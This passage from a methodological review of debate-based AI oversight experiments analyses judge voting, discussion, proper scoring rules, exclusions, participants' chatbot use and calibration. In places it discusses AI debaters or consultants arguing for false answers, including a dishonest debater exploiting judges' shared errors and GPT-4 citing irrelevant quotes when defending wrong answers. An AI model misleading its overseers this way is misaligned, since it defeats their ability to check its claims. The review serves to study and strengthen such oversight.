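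Khan and colleagues tested both rules on their main data, along with a version that squares the confidences and one that follows the single most confident judge. They had four to eight judgments for each question under each protocol. For every group size, they averaged accuracy over all possible groups of those judgments. All the rules improved accuracy in both debate and consultancy. The confidence-weighted rules did best, raising debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% with six votes.

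Six independent judges who are each right 88% of the time would reach almost 99% by majority vote, with a coin flip to settle ties, so these groups did nearly as well as independent judges would. But the test had only 47 questions, each worth about 2 points, so the difference between 95% and 98% is one or two questions. The published range is also slightly optimistic, as a top judge's score is, because it comes from the rules that performed best out of several.

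The judges' errors were probably close to independent because each judge read a different transcript, so the vote combined six debates as well as six judges. Khan and colleagues leave open whether the improvement came mainly from correcting judges' mistakes or debaters' mistakes. A direct test would compare groups who all read the same transcript with groups whose members each read a different one. The answer matters for costs, because if debaters are the main source of error, one judge reading several debates might do as well as several judges.

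### Mistakes that judges share

Voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges make. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time on nine questions out of ten, but the tenth is misleading and only 25% of them get it right. Their average accuracy is still 88%. A majority of three, however, is right only 91% of the time, compared with 96% for judges with the same average accuracy whose errors are independent. Adding more judges doesn't help, because a larger group is even more likely to get the misleading question wrong. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 90%, the share of questions that most people get right. Groups made of copies of one language model are especially prone to this problem, since the copies tend to share their errors.

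Carro and colleagues studied voting among people who were likely to share mistakes. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, many of whom had started with the same false belief about the topic. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

These increases of 19.4 points measure the effect of the debate on groups, not the advantage of three judges over one. Of the 216 people in the groups, 19.9% switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 6.9% switched the other way. Individual accuracy therefore rose by 13 points without any voting.

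The benefit of voting itself was much smaller. The group members came from three experiments in which about 59% of people were right after the debate. Three independent judges at that level would produce a correct majority about 63% of the time, and Carro and colleagues found 62.5%. But with 72 groups the standard error is nearly 6 points, so the result is also compatible with no benefit from voting. There is also no good evidence that weighting votes by confidence was better than counting them equally, because weighting gave the correct answer in only two more groups, 47 (65.3%) instead of 45.

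Shared beliefs had a much larger effect. In 36 of the 72 groups, most people started with the correct general belief about the topic, and 30 of these groups were right after the debate. In the other 36, most people started with the false belief, and only 15 groups were right. The overall figure of 62.5% therefore depends on having equal numbers of the two kinds of group. If 70% of a population held the false belief, about 78% of randomly chosen groups of three would have a majority who held it. At the same success rates, groups would be right only about 51% of the time.

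Carro and colleagues also formed their groups after the experiments, from people who had never voted together, and a different division of the same people would have given a somewhat different result. Averaging over every possible group, as Khan and colleagues did, removes this source of chance. One advantage of forming groups afterwards is that members could not influence each other's verdicts. But some choices about how to form and weight the groups may affect the result, so researchers should make these choices before looking at the data.

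This dependence on shared beliefs matters when debate is used for oversight. In theoretical work cited by Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues argue that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. Even a large jury would offer little protection if its members all had the same weakness.

### Discussion among judges

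Judges could also talk before giving a final verdict. Unlike voting, discussion could in principle let a judge who has noticed a decisive piece of evidence point it out to the rest. But it can also spread a mistake, or lead judges to adopt the majority's view without a good reason.

Carro and colleagues tested discussion with 127 people, who read a debate, gave their own verdicts, and then entered online chat rooms in groups of two to four. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and ended the conversation after three to ten minutes. Participants then gave a second verdict. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, because six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it.

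After the discussion, people were no more likely to be right, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Researchers who took confidence as a sign of accuracy would wrongly conclude that discussion had helped.

Only 13 people changed their answers, and the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 5, so it does not rule out a modest benefit. Even this range treats the participants as independent, although people in the same room influence each other. For their own test, Carro and colleagues therefore calculated the net change in each room and compared the total with the totals they got by randomly reversing the sign of each room's change.

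In another experiment, 105 people each held a discussion with two language models instead of other participants. The models argued for opposing answers, and the participants did not know who or what they were talking to. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three correct answers, which was not statistically significant. Confidence again rose by 5 points.

Carro and colleagues conclude that voting produced the largest gains of their group methods, but this does not show that groups should vote instead of talking. The voting figures count groups, while the discussion figures count individuals. After the human discussions, 62.2% of individuals were right, almost the same as the 62.5% of groups that reached a correct majority. Discussion participants had also started out more accurate, which left less room for improvement. A fair comparison would randomly assign groups to vote with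 or without discussion and score the group's verdict in both cases. Each person should still record a private answer before any discussion, because researchers cannot tell afterwards what members would have decided independently.

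## Paying and scoring judges, and checking their effort

Two equally skilled judges can reach different verdicts because one reads the transcript carefully and the other skims it. Researchers try to control effort with pay, scores and attention checks, but these can also change the result, sometimes more for one protocol than for the other.

Careless judging usually makes a real difference harder to detect. If a tenth of the judges guess at random under both protocols, a true 10-point advantage for debate will show up as 9 points, and the study will need about 23% more judgments to have the same chance of detecting it.

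### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Michael and colleagues scored judges at the end of every session with the formula

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, a judge who was certain of the right answer would score zero, a judge who stayed at 50% would score −1, and a judge who was certain of the wrong answer would score minus infinity.

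Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. Suppose a judge thinks answer A is correct with probability *q* but reports *r*. The judge's expected score is

*q* log₂(*r*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *r*) − 0.05*t*.

The last term does not depend on the report. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives *q*/*r* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which holds only when *r* = *q*. This is a maximum because the curve bends downwards everywhere. Reporting *r* instead of *q* lowers the expected score by

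*q* log₂(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two sets match and positive otherwise. A scoring rule is called strictly proper if the honest report is always the single best one.

More obvious rules do not have this property. If the score were *p*, a judge who believed A with 90% confidence would expect 0.82 from an honest report and 0.90 from claiming certainty. The table shows the same judge's expected score for different reports under the logarithmic rule, without the charge for rounds. The last column shows the expected penalty under the quadratic rule, which is also proper. Its usual form is (1 − *p*)², where lower is better.

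| Report for A | Log score if A is right | Log score if A is wrong | Expected log score | Expected quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.64 | 0.130 |
| 90% (honest) | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.47 | 0.090 |
| 95% | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.50 | 0.093 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −0.68 | 0.098 |

A judge who exaggerates to 99% will score slightly better nine times out of ten and much worse the tenth time. A judge who has not yet had a bad result could easily conclude that exaggerating improves their score.

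Khan and colleagues had this problem with the quadratic rule. During training, they showed judges an overall score based on it, hoping to encourage accurate probabilities. Judges found the score confusing, and many thought the best strategy was to always give maximum confidence. The mistake is understandable because the interface capped reports at 95%, so a judge who believed 90% and entered the maximum would have lost almost nothing on average, as the table shows. The loss is larger when the judge is unsure. At a true belief of 60%, entering 95% raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.36.

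After the selection phase, Khan and colleagues removed the score, told judges to aim for accurate confidence, and paid them to spend one to two hours on an online calibration game run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Even a proper scoring rule only encourages honesty if judges understand it. Michael and colleagues made their rule easier to follow by showing judges, before they submitted, the score they would get if each answer turned out to be correct.

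Only the final probabilities counted towards the score. The debaters could see the judge's earlier probabilities, and Michael and colleagues argue that judges had no reason to misreport these either. But a judge could have pretended to be undecided to draw out more evidence, without lowering their score.

### Hourly pay and the leaderboard

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores, and used the scores only to rank them on a leaderboard. They asked participants to maximise their average score. Khan and colleagues also paid a flat rate, $35 an hour, through training, selection and the experiments.

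Judges paid by the hour gain nothing by rushing, whereas a fixed fee per task pays more per hour to those who finish quickly. But hourly pay gives judges no financial reason to be accurate, so they have to care about the task, their reputation or being hired again.

A leaderboard gives judges a reason to do well, but their goal becomes beating other people rather than maximising their own expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan, 2021) studies contests in which several forecasters compete for a single prize. Proper scoring rules encourage honesty when every forecaster is paid according to score, but when only the top scorer wins, forecasters can often improve their chances by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe.

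An example shows how strong this temptation can be. Suppose 19 judges each decide eight debates, knowing they have a 90% chance of being right in each. If all of them report honestly, each has about a 5% chance of finishing first. Now suppose one judge reports 99% every time. This judge gets all eight right 43% of the time and then beats every honest rival, including those who also got all eight right. The judge's chance of finishing first rises from about 5% to 43%, although the expected score per debate falls from −0.47 to −0.68.

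The incentive in the actual study was weaker. The leaderboard carried no prize, and some judges may have cared more about finishing above average than about coming first. A judge with a comfortable lead would also have had reason to be cautious, so the distortion could have differed between people and changed over time. Judges in all four settings were overconfident when they reported more than 90%. Gambling for rank would cause this, but people are often overconfident without any contest.

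This kind of exaggeration would not change the headline accuracies, because a judge who moves from 90% to 99% still favours the same answer. It does affect results that use the size of the probabilities, such as votes weighted by confidence.

Witkowski and colleagues propose two contest designs that restore honesty. In the first, the most accurate forecaster is the most likely to win. The second is almost certain to pick the best forecaster once there are enough events, but it keeps forecasters honest only if they would not use the outcome of one event to revise their beliefs about another. Judges who answer several questions about the same story might not meet that condition.

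A debate study does not need a winner among its judges, so researchers can avoid the problem by rewarding each judge separately. For example, they could enter each judge in a separate lottery for a bonus, where the chance of winning rises linearly with the judge's quadratic score. Each judge would then maximise their chance of the bonus by reporting honestly, whatever the other judges did. The logarithmic score is less suitable for this because it has no lower limit, and a probability of winning cannot fall below zero.

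### When judges stop too soon

Errors from lack of care were common even among these well-paid or motivated judges. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 38% of the wrong debate verdicts involved inattention, and 25% came after a single round. In 8%, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate before either side could respond to the new reasoning. In 17%, the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question. These categories overlap.

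Khan and colleagues attributed 25% of judges' wrong debate verdicts to inattention. In another 4%, the judge's written explanation supported one answer, but the judge accidentally selected the other. The published percentages imply about 57 wrong verdicts in nearly 490 debates, so roughly 14 involved inattention and two were accidental selections. Inattention contributed to wrong verdicts in about 3% of all debates, compared with about 6% in the earlier study. The difference may reflect training, the fixed length of the debates, or how strictly each team applied the label "inattention".

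Both teams looked for these causes only in wrong verdicts, so they probably underestimated how often judges were careless. A judge who misses the main argument and guesses will sometimes be right, and a misclick can turn a wrong verdict into a right one.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges' inattention contributed to about five wrong verdicts in 96 human consultancies (5%), nearly the same rate as in debate. Stopping after one round contributed to errors in about 2% of consultancies and 4% of debates, so more patient judging would, if anything, have raised accuracy slightly more in debate than in consultancy.

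The score was meant to keep judges from stopping too early. Michael and colleagues deducted points for each round because an endless debate could reveal the whole story and would then no longer test whether a judge can manage with limited time and information. They set the deduction at 0.05 so that a judge at 90% confidence would benefit from another round even if it raised their confidence only to 92%. Before the deduction, that rise improves the expected score by 0.07, from −0.47 to −0.40. They suggest that judges still stopped too early because the score did not account for the time and effort of judging another round.

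The charge may also have been higher than this calculation suggests. A judge at 90% cannot know that the next round will raise their confidence, because an honest 90% already allows for the chance that new evidence will favour the other side. Suppose the judge is equally likely to end the round at 92% or 88%. Their expected score would then be, on average, only about 0.003 better than if they stopped now, far less than the charge of 0.05. The round is worth the charge only if it is likely to move the judge about 7.5 points up or down. Some judges who stopped early may therefore have been responding sensibly to the score.

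On average, though, human debates were worth continuing, because each round improved the judge's log score by 0.09, nearly twice the penalty for a round. In human consultancy, each round improved it by only 0.01, and the average final score was −1.24. Michael and colleagues note that the average judge would have done better in consultancy by stopping at the start with 50% on each answer, which scores −1. Instead, judges continued for four rounds on average. They evidently wanted to find the answer, or hoped to do better than they did, and were not simply maximising their scores. This helped the study, because judges who gave up at 50% would have provided no useful data about consultancy.

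Michael and colleagues suggest requiring judges to continue for at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind, or rewarding correct answers more. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing every session at three rounds. When they surveyed their judges partway through the project, none of the 16 who replied said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. A fixed length also removes one source of variation between judges, but it makes some judges read on after they have lost interest.

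Another safeguard is to require a written reason for every verdict, as Khan and colleagues did. This makes it harder for judges to click through without reading, and it allowed the researchers to identify accidental choices. Researchers who want to correct accidental choices should check the explanations for all verdicts before they know which are right, because correcting only the wrong ones would inflate the measured accuracy.

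### Attention checks and exclusions

Judges who take part only once have no reputation to protect, so online studies rely more on removing careless participants afterwards. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, dropping roughly 27%. They removed people who failed an attention check or finished unusually fast. They also removed some people at random from conditions where too many had started with the same general belief about the topic.

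After reading the debate or taking part in the consultancy, participants answered an attention check, which was a question about an uncontroversial point in the subject under discussion. Asking it afterwards can bias the comparison, because the protocol may affect who passes. Two debaters might mention the relevant point more often than one consultant, or a confusing exchange might cause careful readers to fail.

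Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good, and each group has 70 attentive judges who are right 70% of the time and 30 inattentive judges who are right half the time. If an attention check removes all 30 inattentive judges from the debate group but only 10 from the consultancy group, the measured accuracies will be 70% and about 66%. Debate will appear more than 4 points better entirely because of the exclusions.

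Excluding judges who finish too quickly has a similar weakness. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate judges read a finished transcript, while consultancy judges also wrote questions and received replies. A minimum time that catches skimmers in one condition may therefore miss them in the other.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by checking attention before participants see anything that differs between conditions. They should also set the exclusion rules in advance, report how many people each rule removed from each condition, and repeat the analysis with everyone included. If the result still holds, the exclusions probably did not cause it.

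Random removal is less worrying because it does not depend on performance, but here it left the two groups somewhat different. In consultancy, 48 of the 80 people (60%) began with the correct general belief, compared with 47 of the 92 in debate (51%). Reweighting both groups to an even split of correct and incorrect initial beliefs raises debate's lead in final accuracy from about 9 points to 11, so the imbalance worked slightly against debate.

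Pay also differed between conditions, averaging £11.48 an hour in consultancy and £16.93 in the debate condition used for the main comparison. Carro and colleagues adjusted payments as they learned how long the tasks took, and offered more for group sessions that needed people to be online together. Some participants also received bonuses.

Better pay might have made the debate judges more careful, or attracted different people if each condition had its own advertisement. Either effect could exaggerate the advantage of debate. However, a higher hourly average does not prove that the researchers offered debate judges more money. Those judges may have received similar fees and finished sooner, which might mean they took less care.

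These problems affect the rise in debate judges' accuracy less, because it was measured in the same people, with the same pay, before and after the debate. But the exclusions may have left people who read unusually carefully, so the rise among all participants could be smaller.

### Participants who ask a chatbot

An online judge can now paste the debate transcript into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult chatbots, websites or books, but researchers cannot tell from an instruction alone whether people complied.

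The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, the platform that Carro and colleagues used. The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of them had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions. The most frequent 5% of users accounted for 64% of the affected submissions.

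That 1% is an average over many kinds of task and may not apply to judging debates. Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid studies, and reading a debate takes longer than answering a short questionnaire. The estimate may be too low because they could see only ChatGPT use, and three quarters of the people who shared their histories also used another AI service more than once a month. It may also be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on ChatGPT more than the average participant does.

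Suspected AI use can vary widely between recruitment platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use in 8% of responses on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. With about 50 people in each group, the Prolific figure represents only four people, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Parrish and colleagues' Mechanical Turk judges worked before ChatGPT existed. A researcher who repeated their study there today might mostly be measuring the judgments of language models.

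Xu and Malkin identified suspected chatbot users mainly by recording when people copied survey questions and pasted in outside text. A rule that removes fast responses would miss these users, because there was no sign that they were quicker. Their median time was about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Comprehension checks were more useful, since 67% of suspected users passed, compared with 91% of the rest. A chatbot could have answered the question easily, so these people were probably answering multiple-choice questions themselves without much thought.

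Debate verdicts are harder to check than essays because a judge only has to choose an answer and enter a number. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, but Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended answers. Participants also risked little by using AI. In 60 submissions where the instructions clearly banned AI and the researchers had made a payment decision, they paid every participant.

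Software agents can also complete a whole study without a person. In early 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine such agents complete a survey 40 times each (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught all nine. A check that recorded attempts to paste text caught two agents every time and never caught the other seven. Some agents ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity, while the most expensive cost $1.81 per survey.

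These agents still seem to be uncommon. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes a test in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. But the agents that Rilla and colleagues tested cost little, so present rates are a poor guide to future ones.

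In their comparison, written answers distinguished agents from people much better than timing or ratings did. Requiring judges to explain each verdict would therefore help detect AI use as well as carelessness. Blocking copy and paste is less effective. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell to roughly 28%, but 29% of the responses were irrelevant or answered open questions with only "yes" or "no".

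The effect on a debate study depends on when participants ask an AI model for help. GPT-5.2 answered about 85% of the questions used by Carro and colleagues correctly before reading any debate, compared with less than half for the human judges. Measured accuracy would therefore rise by about 0.4 percentage points for every 1% of participants who copied its answers. This hardly matters at the 1% rate, but at 8% it would add about 3 points.

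If participants in both conditions relied on a chatbot from the start, they would already be right before the session, and both protocols would look less useful. If they used it only for the final verdict, the debate would appear to have persuaded them. This second pattern is plausible because Sehgal and colleagues found that people usually asked for help with particular parts of a study and rarely throughout. Participants who consult the same chatbot are also likely to share its mistakes.

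Removing suspected AI users can bias a comparison in the same way as a late attention check. If more people use a chatbot in consultancy because it takes longer, or if its live questions give researchers more text in which to spot chatbot use, researchers will remove more people from that condition. They could instead record copying and pasting in the same way under both protocols, ask everyone for an explanation, and report results with and without the suspected cases.

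## Asking judges how confident they are

A verdict shows only which answer a judge chose. If the judge also gives a probability, researchers can see how close the choice was and detect changes that don't affect accuracy, such as a judge moving from 60% to 90% on the right answer. An overseer could also act on confident verdicts and send doubtful cases to someone else. Michael and colleagues hope that debate can "fail gracefully," meaning that when the debaters leave a question too confusing to settle, the judge ends up unsure instead of confidently wrong.

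The usefulness of judges' confidence ratings depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence on many questions gets about 80% of them right.

### The Brier score and expected calibration error

The Brier score is the quadratic penalty averaged over all *n* judgments:

(1/*n*) Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability given to the correct answer in judgment *i*. A judge who is always certain and always right scores zero, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every score, so Brier scores from different studies are not always comparable.

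To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort judgments into bins by confidence, usually 10 percentage points wide. In each bin *b*, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign. They then average these differences, giving more weight to bins with more judgments:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*n*) × |share right in *b* − average confidence in *b*|.

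The table works through both measures for eight judgments.

| Confidence | Judgments | Right | Gap between confidence and share right | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 5 points | 0.013 | 0.505 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 | 25 points | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 20 points | 0.100 | 0.910 |
| All | 8 | 6 | – | 0.175 | 1.540 |

The ECE is 0.175, and the Brier score is 1.540/8, or 0.19. One wrong verdict given at 95% confidence accounts for more than half of the Brier score. The ECE combines underconfidence at 75% with overconfidence at 95%, so it does not show which way the judge tends to err. The judge's average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 75%, so it is slightly overconfident overall.

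A low ECE does not mean a judge is useful, since someone who guesses every answer and reports 50% is perfectly calibrated. When Michael and colleagues pooled the probabilities that judges gave at every turn, AI debate had the lowest ECE of their four settings. They suspect this was because judges of AI debates often stayed between 50% and 60%, where they were better calibrated than elsewhere.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A judge who is right with probability *p* and always reports *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average. That is 0.11 at the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues measured in debate, and 0.17 at the 78% they measured in consultancy. They interpret the lower Brier scores in debate as better calibration, but some of the difference would appear even if judges were equally well calibrated under both protocols.

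### Overconfidence and underconfidence

In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, the final verdicts had an expected calibration error of 0.11. The error was 0.17 in human consultancy, 0.16 in AI debate and 0.17 in AI consultancy. Below 90% confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debate and overconfident in human consultancy. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every setting.

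When judges finished a human debate with at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time. Faulty answer keys explain part of this gap, but the judges knew they had to pick the answer in the key, so a well-calibrated judge would have allowed for mistakes in it.

Khan and colleagues found that their judges were underconfident in debate. The confidence scale may be part of the reason, because it ran only from 5% to 95%. A judge who was certain had to enter 95%, and would look underconfident if those verdicts were right 98% of the time. The judges had also practised giving calibrated probabilities, which may have taught them to be cautious. The transcripts are a less likely cause, because GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident when it judged the same ones.

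Rahman and colleagues measured judges' confidence before and after each session. The Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Judges were overconfident under both protocols, especially when they reported confidence above 80%. The table compares each score with that of a judge who is equally accurate but always reports that accuracy as their confidence, to separate the effect of confidence from that of accuracy.

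| Time of judgment | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always reporting that accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

A little over half of the improvement in debate came from judges being right more often, and the rest came from more appropriate confidence. In consultancy, accuracy barely changed, so nearly all of the decline came from misplaced confidence. Among people with mainstream views of COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancy and by 10 in debate.

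Even after debate, judges would have had a better Brier score if they had entered 70% every time. One reason may be how the study asked for confidence. Judges first chose "true" or "false" and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Read as a probability, a rating of 20 would mean that the judge thought the other answer was more likely. Some judges gave ratings below 40, and they probably meant that they were barely sure. If such a judge is right half the time, a rating of 20 produces an average penalty of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a rating of 50.

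Both protocols used this scale, and the Brier scores before debate and before consultancy were almost the same, so the scale alone is unlikely to explain why the scores then moved in opposite directions. The choice of judges might explain some of the difference. Rahman and colleagues picked 51 of the 68 consultancy judges for the debate phase, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges started out no better calibrated, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

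Carro and colleagues' scale has the same ambiguity, since it runs from 0 for "not at all confident" to 100 for "extremely confident". Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a probability for each answer, as Michael and colleagues did, or by offering only values from 50% to 100% for the chosen answer.

### How small samples inflate calibration error

Even perfectly calibrated judges will almost never have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If they make 154 judgments, spread evenly over five confidence bins from 50–60% to 90–100%, each bin holds about 31. In the 70–80% bin, about 75% of the answers should be right, but with so few judgments the observed share has a standard error of 7.8 points. It will differ from 75% by about 6 points on average, and the ECE counts a difference in either direction as error.

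For a bin with confidence *c* and *m* judgments, the expected gap due to chance alone is about

0.8 × √( *c*(1 − *c*) / *m* ).

Averaging this over the five bins gives the ECE that perfectly calibrated judges would show in samples the same size as Michael and colleagues'.

| Setting | Judgments | ECE expected from perfectly calibrated judges | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 0.057 | 0.11 |
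| Human consultancy | 96 | 0.072 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 0.081 | 0.17 |

The expected values are rough because the actual judgments were not spread evenly. Doubling the number of bins would raise them by about 40%. Researchers can't simply subtract the expected values from the reported figures, because chance adds less to the ECE when the real calibration errors are large.

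The difference in sample size could account for up to about 0.015 of the 0.06 gap in expected calibration error (ECE) between human debate and human consultancy. Random variation is a bigger concern because, with samples of 154 and 96, the difference between two ECEs has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, depending on how large the true calibration errors are. A gap of 0.06 is therefore weak evidence that debate improved calibration.

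Michael and colleagues also drew calibration curves from the probabilities at every turn, which put more data in each bin, and debate again had a lower ECE than consultancy. But one judge's successive probabilities in a debate are closely related, so the extra data points add less information than independent ones would. Rahman and colleagues provide stronger support, because they found a large difference in Brier scores, also in favor of debate, with 448 sessions per protocol.

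Researchers could compare ECEs more fairly by repeatedly drawing 96 of the 154 debates at random and averaging the results, so that both protocols have the same sample size. They could also simulate perfectly calibrated judges who report the same confidences as the real ones, and publish the simulated ECE next to the measured one. Small samples make the Brier score less precise, but they do not bias it upwards as they do ECE.

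### Confidence after checking an AI's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether judges become better calibrated when they have more time and can check facts for themselves. Their participants checked an AI system's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right. In both experiments, the system was right on 75% of the questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

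In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 questions with two possible answers. They gave a probability at the start, again after reading an answer written by GPT-4, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

After the research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. People without the list roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer between the second and third reports. This does not show that they could tell right answers from wrong ones, because GPT-4 was usually right and trusting it more would also have raised those odds on average. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, about what people would have achieved by accepting every answer.

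The first experiment is closer to debate. Its 192 participants each answered four questions and could question GPT-3.5 before giving a final probability. Half of them first read an argument for each answer, as in a single-round debate. Talking to the model multiplied the odds that participants gave to its preferred answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by more than 2 when it was wrong.

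People who had read both arguments deferred less to the model. They roughly tripled their odds on the model's answer, while the others increased theirs about fivefold. They were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73% compared with 69%). Yet their Brier score was worse (0.376 compared with 0.329).

Recchia and colleagues explain that people who saw no arguments were more confident in the model's answers, and those answers were usually right. They warn that the result may not hold in other conditions. In consultancy, where the adviser is right only half the time, the same confidence would produce a bad Brier score. A Brier score from a mostly accurate assistant is therefore a poor guide to how well people would judge an adviser that often argues for false answers.

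Recchia and colleagues ran many of their tests on the log-odds of the stated probability instead of the probability itself. Log-odds magnify differences near the ends of the scale. A move from 95% to 99% counts for more than a move from 50% to 80%, so a few people who tend to enter extreme numbers can have a large influence. Recchia and colleagues limited this influence by treating any probability above 99% as 99% and any below 1% as 1%.

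### Setting aside doubtful verdicts

An overseer who wants fewer mistakes can accept only verdicts above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold leaves more questions unanswered, but if confidence is informative, the accepted verdicts become more accurate. Three studies report how accurate the most confident verdicts were.

| Study | Confidence required | Share of verdicts kept | Accuracy of all verdicts | Accuracy of kept verdicts |
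|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 95% | – | 84% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, debate without questions from the judge | 75% | 65% | 88% | 94% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 85 out of 100 | 27.6% | 61.3% | 75.0% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that highly confident debate verdicts are reliable. If their 953 judgments were divided evenly among the four protocols, about 155 debate verdicts passed the confidence threshold and about nine of those were wrong. The standard error is then about 2 points, which puts the true accuracy between about 90% and 98%. The published figures also imply that verdicts below the threshold were right about 77% of the time. That is 17 points lower than for the confident verdicts, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

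The evidence from Carro and colleagues is more limited. They combined verdicts from people who had only read a debate with verdicts that others gave before a group discussion or a vote. The published percentages fit 217 verdicts, of which 60 passed the threshold, including 45 (75%) that were right. The standard error is 5.6 points, so the true accuracy could be from about 64% to 86%. The range should be somewhat wider because some of these people read the same debates.

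A quarter of the verdicts that judges gave with a confidence of 85 or more were wrong. Confidence still carried information in this study, since only 56% of the other 157 verdicts were right. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 made little difference, as accuracy was already 74% at 75. An overseer who needed 95% accuracy could not have reached it at either threshold, and would have had to settle nearly three quarters of the cases another way.

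Confident verdicts were therefore more reliable than doubtful ones in both studies, but how reliable they were depended on the judges' baseline accuracy. A confidence threshold that works in one study may also fail in another because the scales differ. A rating of 75 on a scale that ends at "extremely confident" does not mean the same as a 75% probability from someone trained to give calibrated answers.

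Khan and colleagues found that debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold they tried. A dishonest consultant can leave out evidence that would have made a judge doubtful, so some of the worst mistakes in consultancy may be made with high confidence, and the filter would miss them. Researchers who plan to report filtered accuracy should choose the threshold in advance, or choose it on half of the questions and test it on the rest.

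Judges' confidence before the session might also help overseers decide which cases to debate. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, final accuracy was 20 points higher with debate than with consultancy among judges who started with low confidence, but only 7 points higher among those who started with high confidence. The p-value of 0.02 for the first figure implies a standard error of nearly 9 points, so the benefit could easily be the same for both groups. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 4 points more among people who were initially unsure, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points with a sample of this size.

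## Ordering the sessions so that learning does not distort the comparison

By the tenth session, a judge has learned from the earlier ones and may also be tired or bored. These changes bias a comparison if one protocol runs mostly before the other, but only add noise if each protocol gets a similar mix of early and late sessions.

### What judges learn from session to session

Judges get better at following an argument about a story they know only from short quotes, and they also learn the debaters' habits. In their group meetings, participants in the study by Michael and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often used few quotes, or irrelevant ones, when defending a wrong answer. They advised each other to demand replies containing only quotes. With human consultants, they suggested laying out a case for the other answer, because a dishonest consultant who tried to disprove it might get caught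 in a lie.

Judges had to pick the answer in the key even if they disagreed with it, so it also helped to know how question writers think and what mistakes they tend to make. A judge who sees the key's answer after every session can learn this even from poorly argued debates.

Judges can also learn when to stop. A judge who ends a debate after one round and turns out to be wrong will probably wait longer next time. But the group also advised judges to consider stopping with low confidence when an AI debater or consultant was giving them little information.

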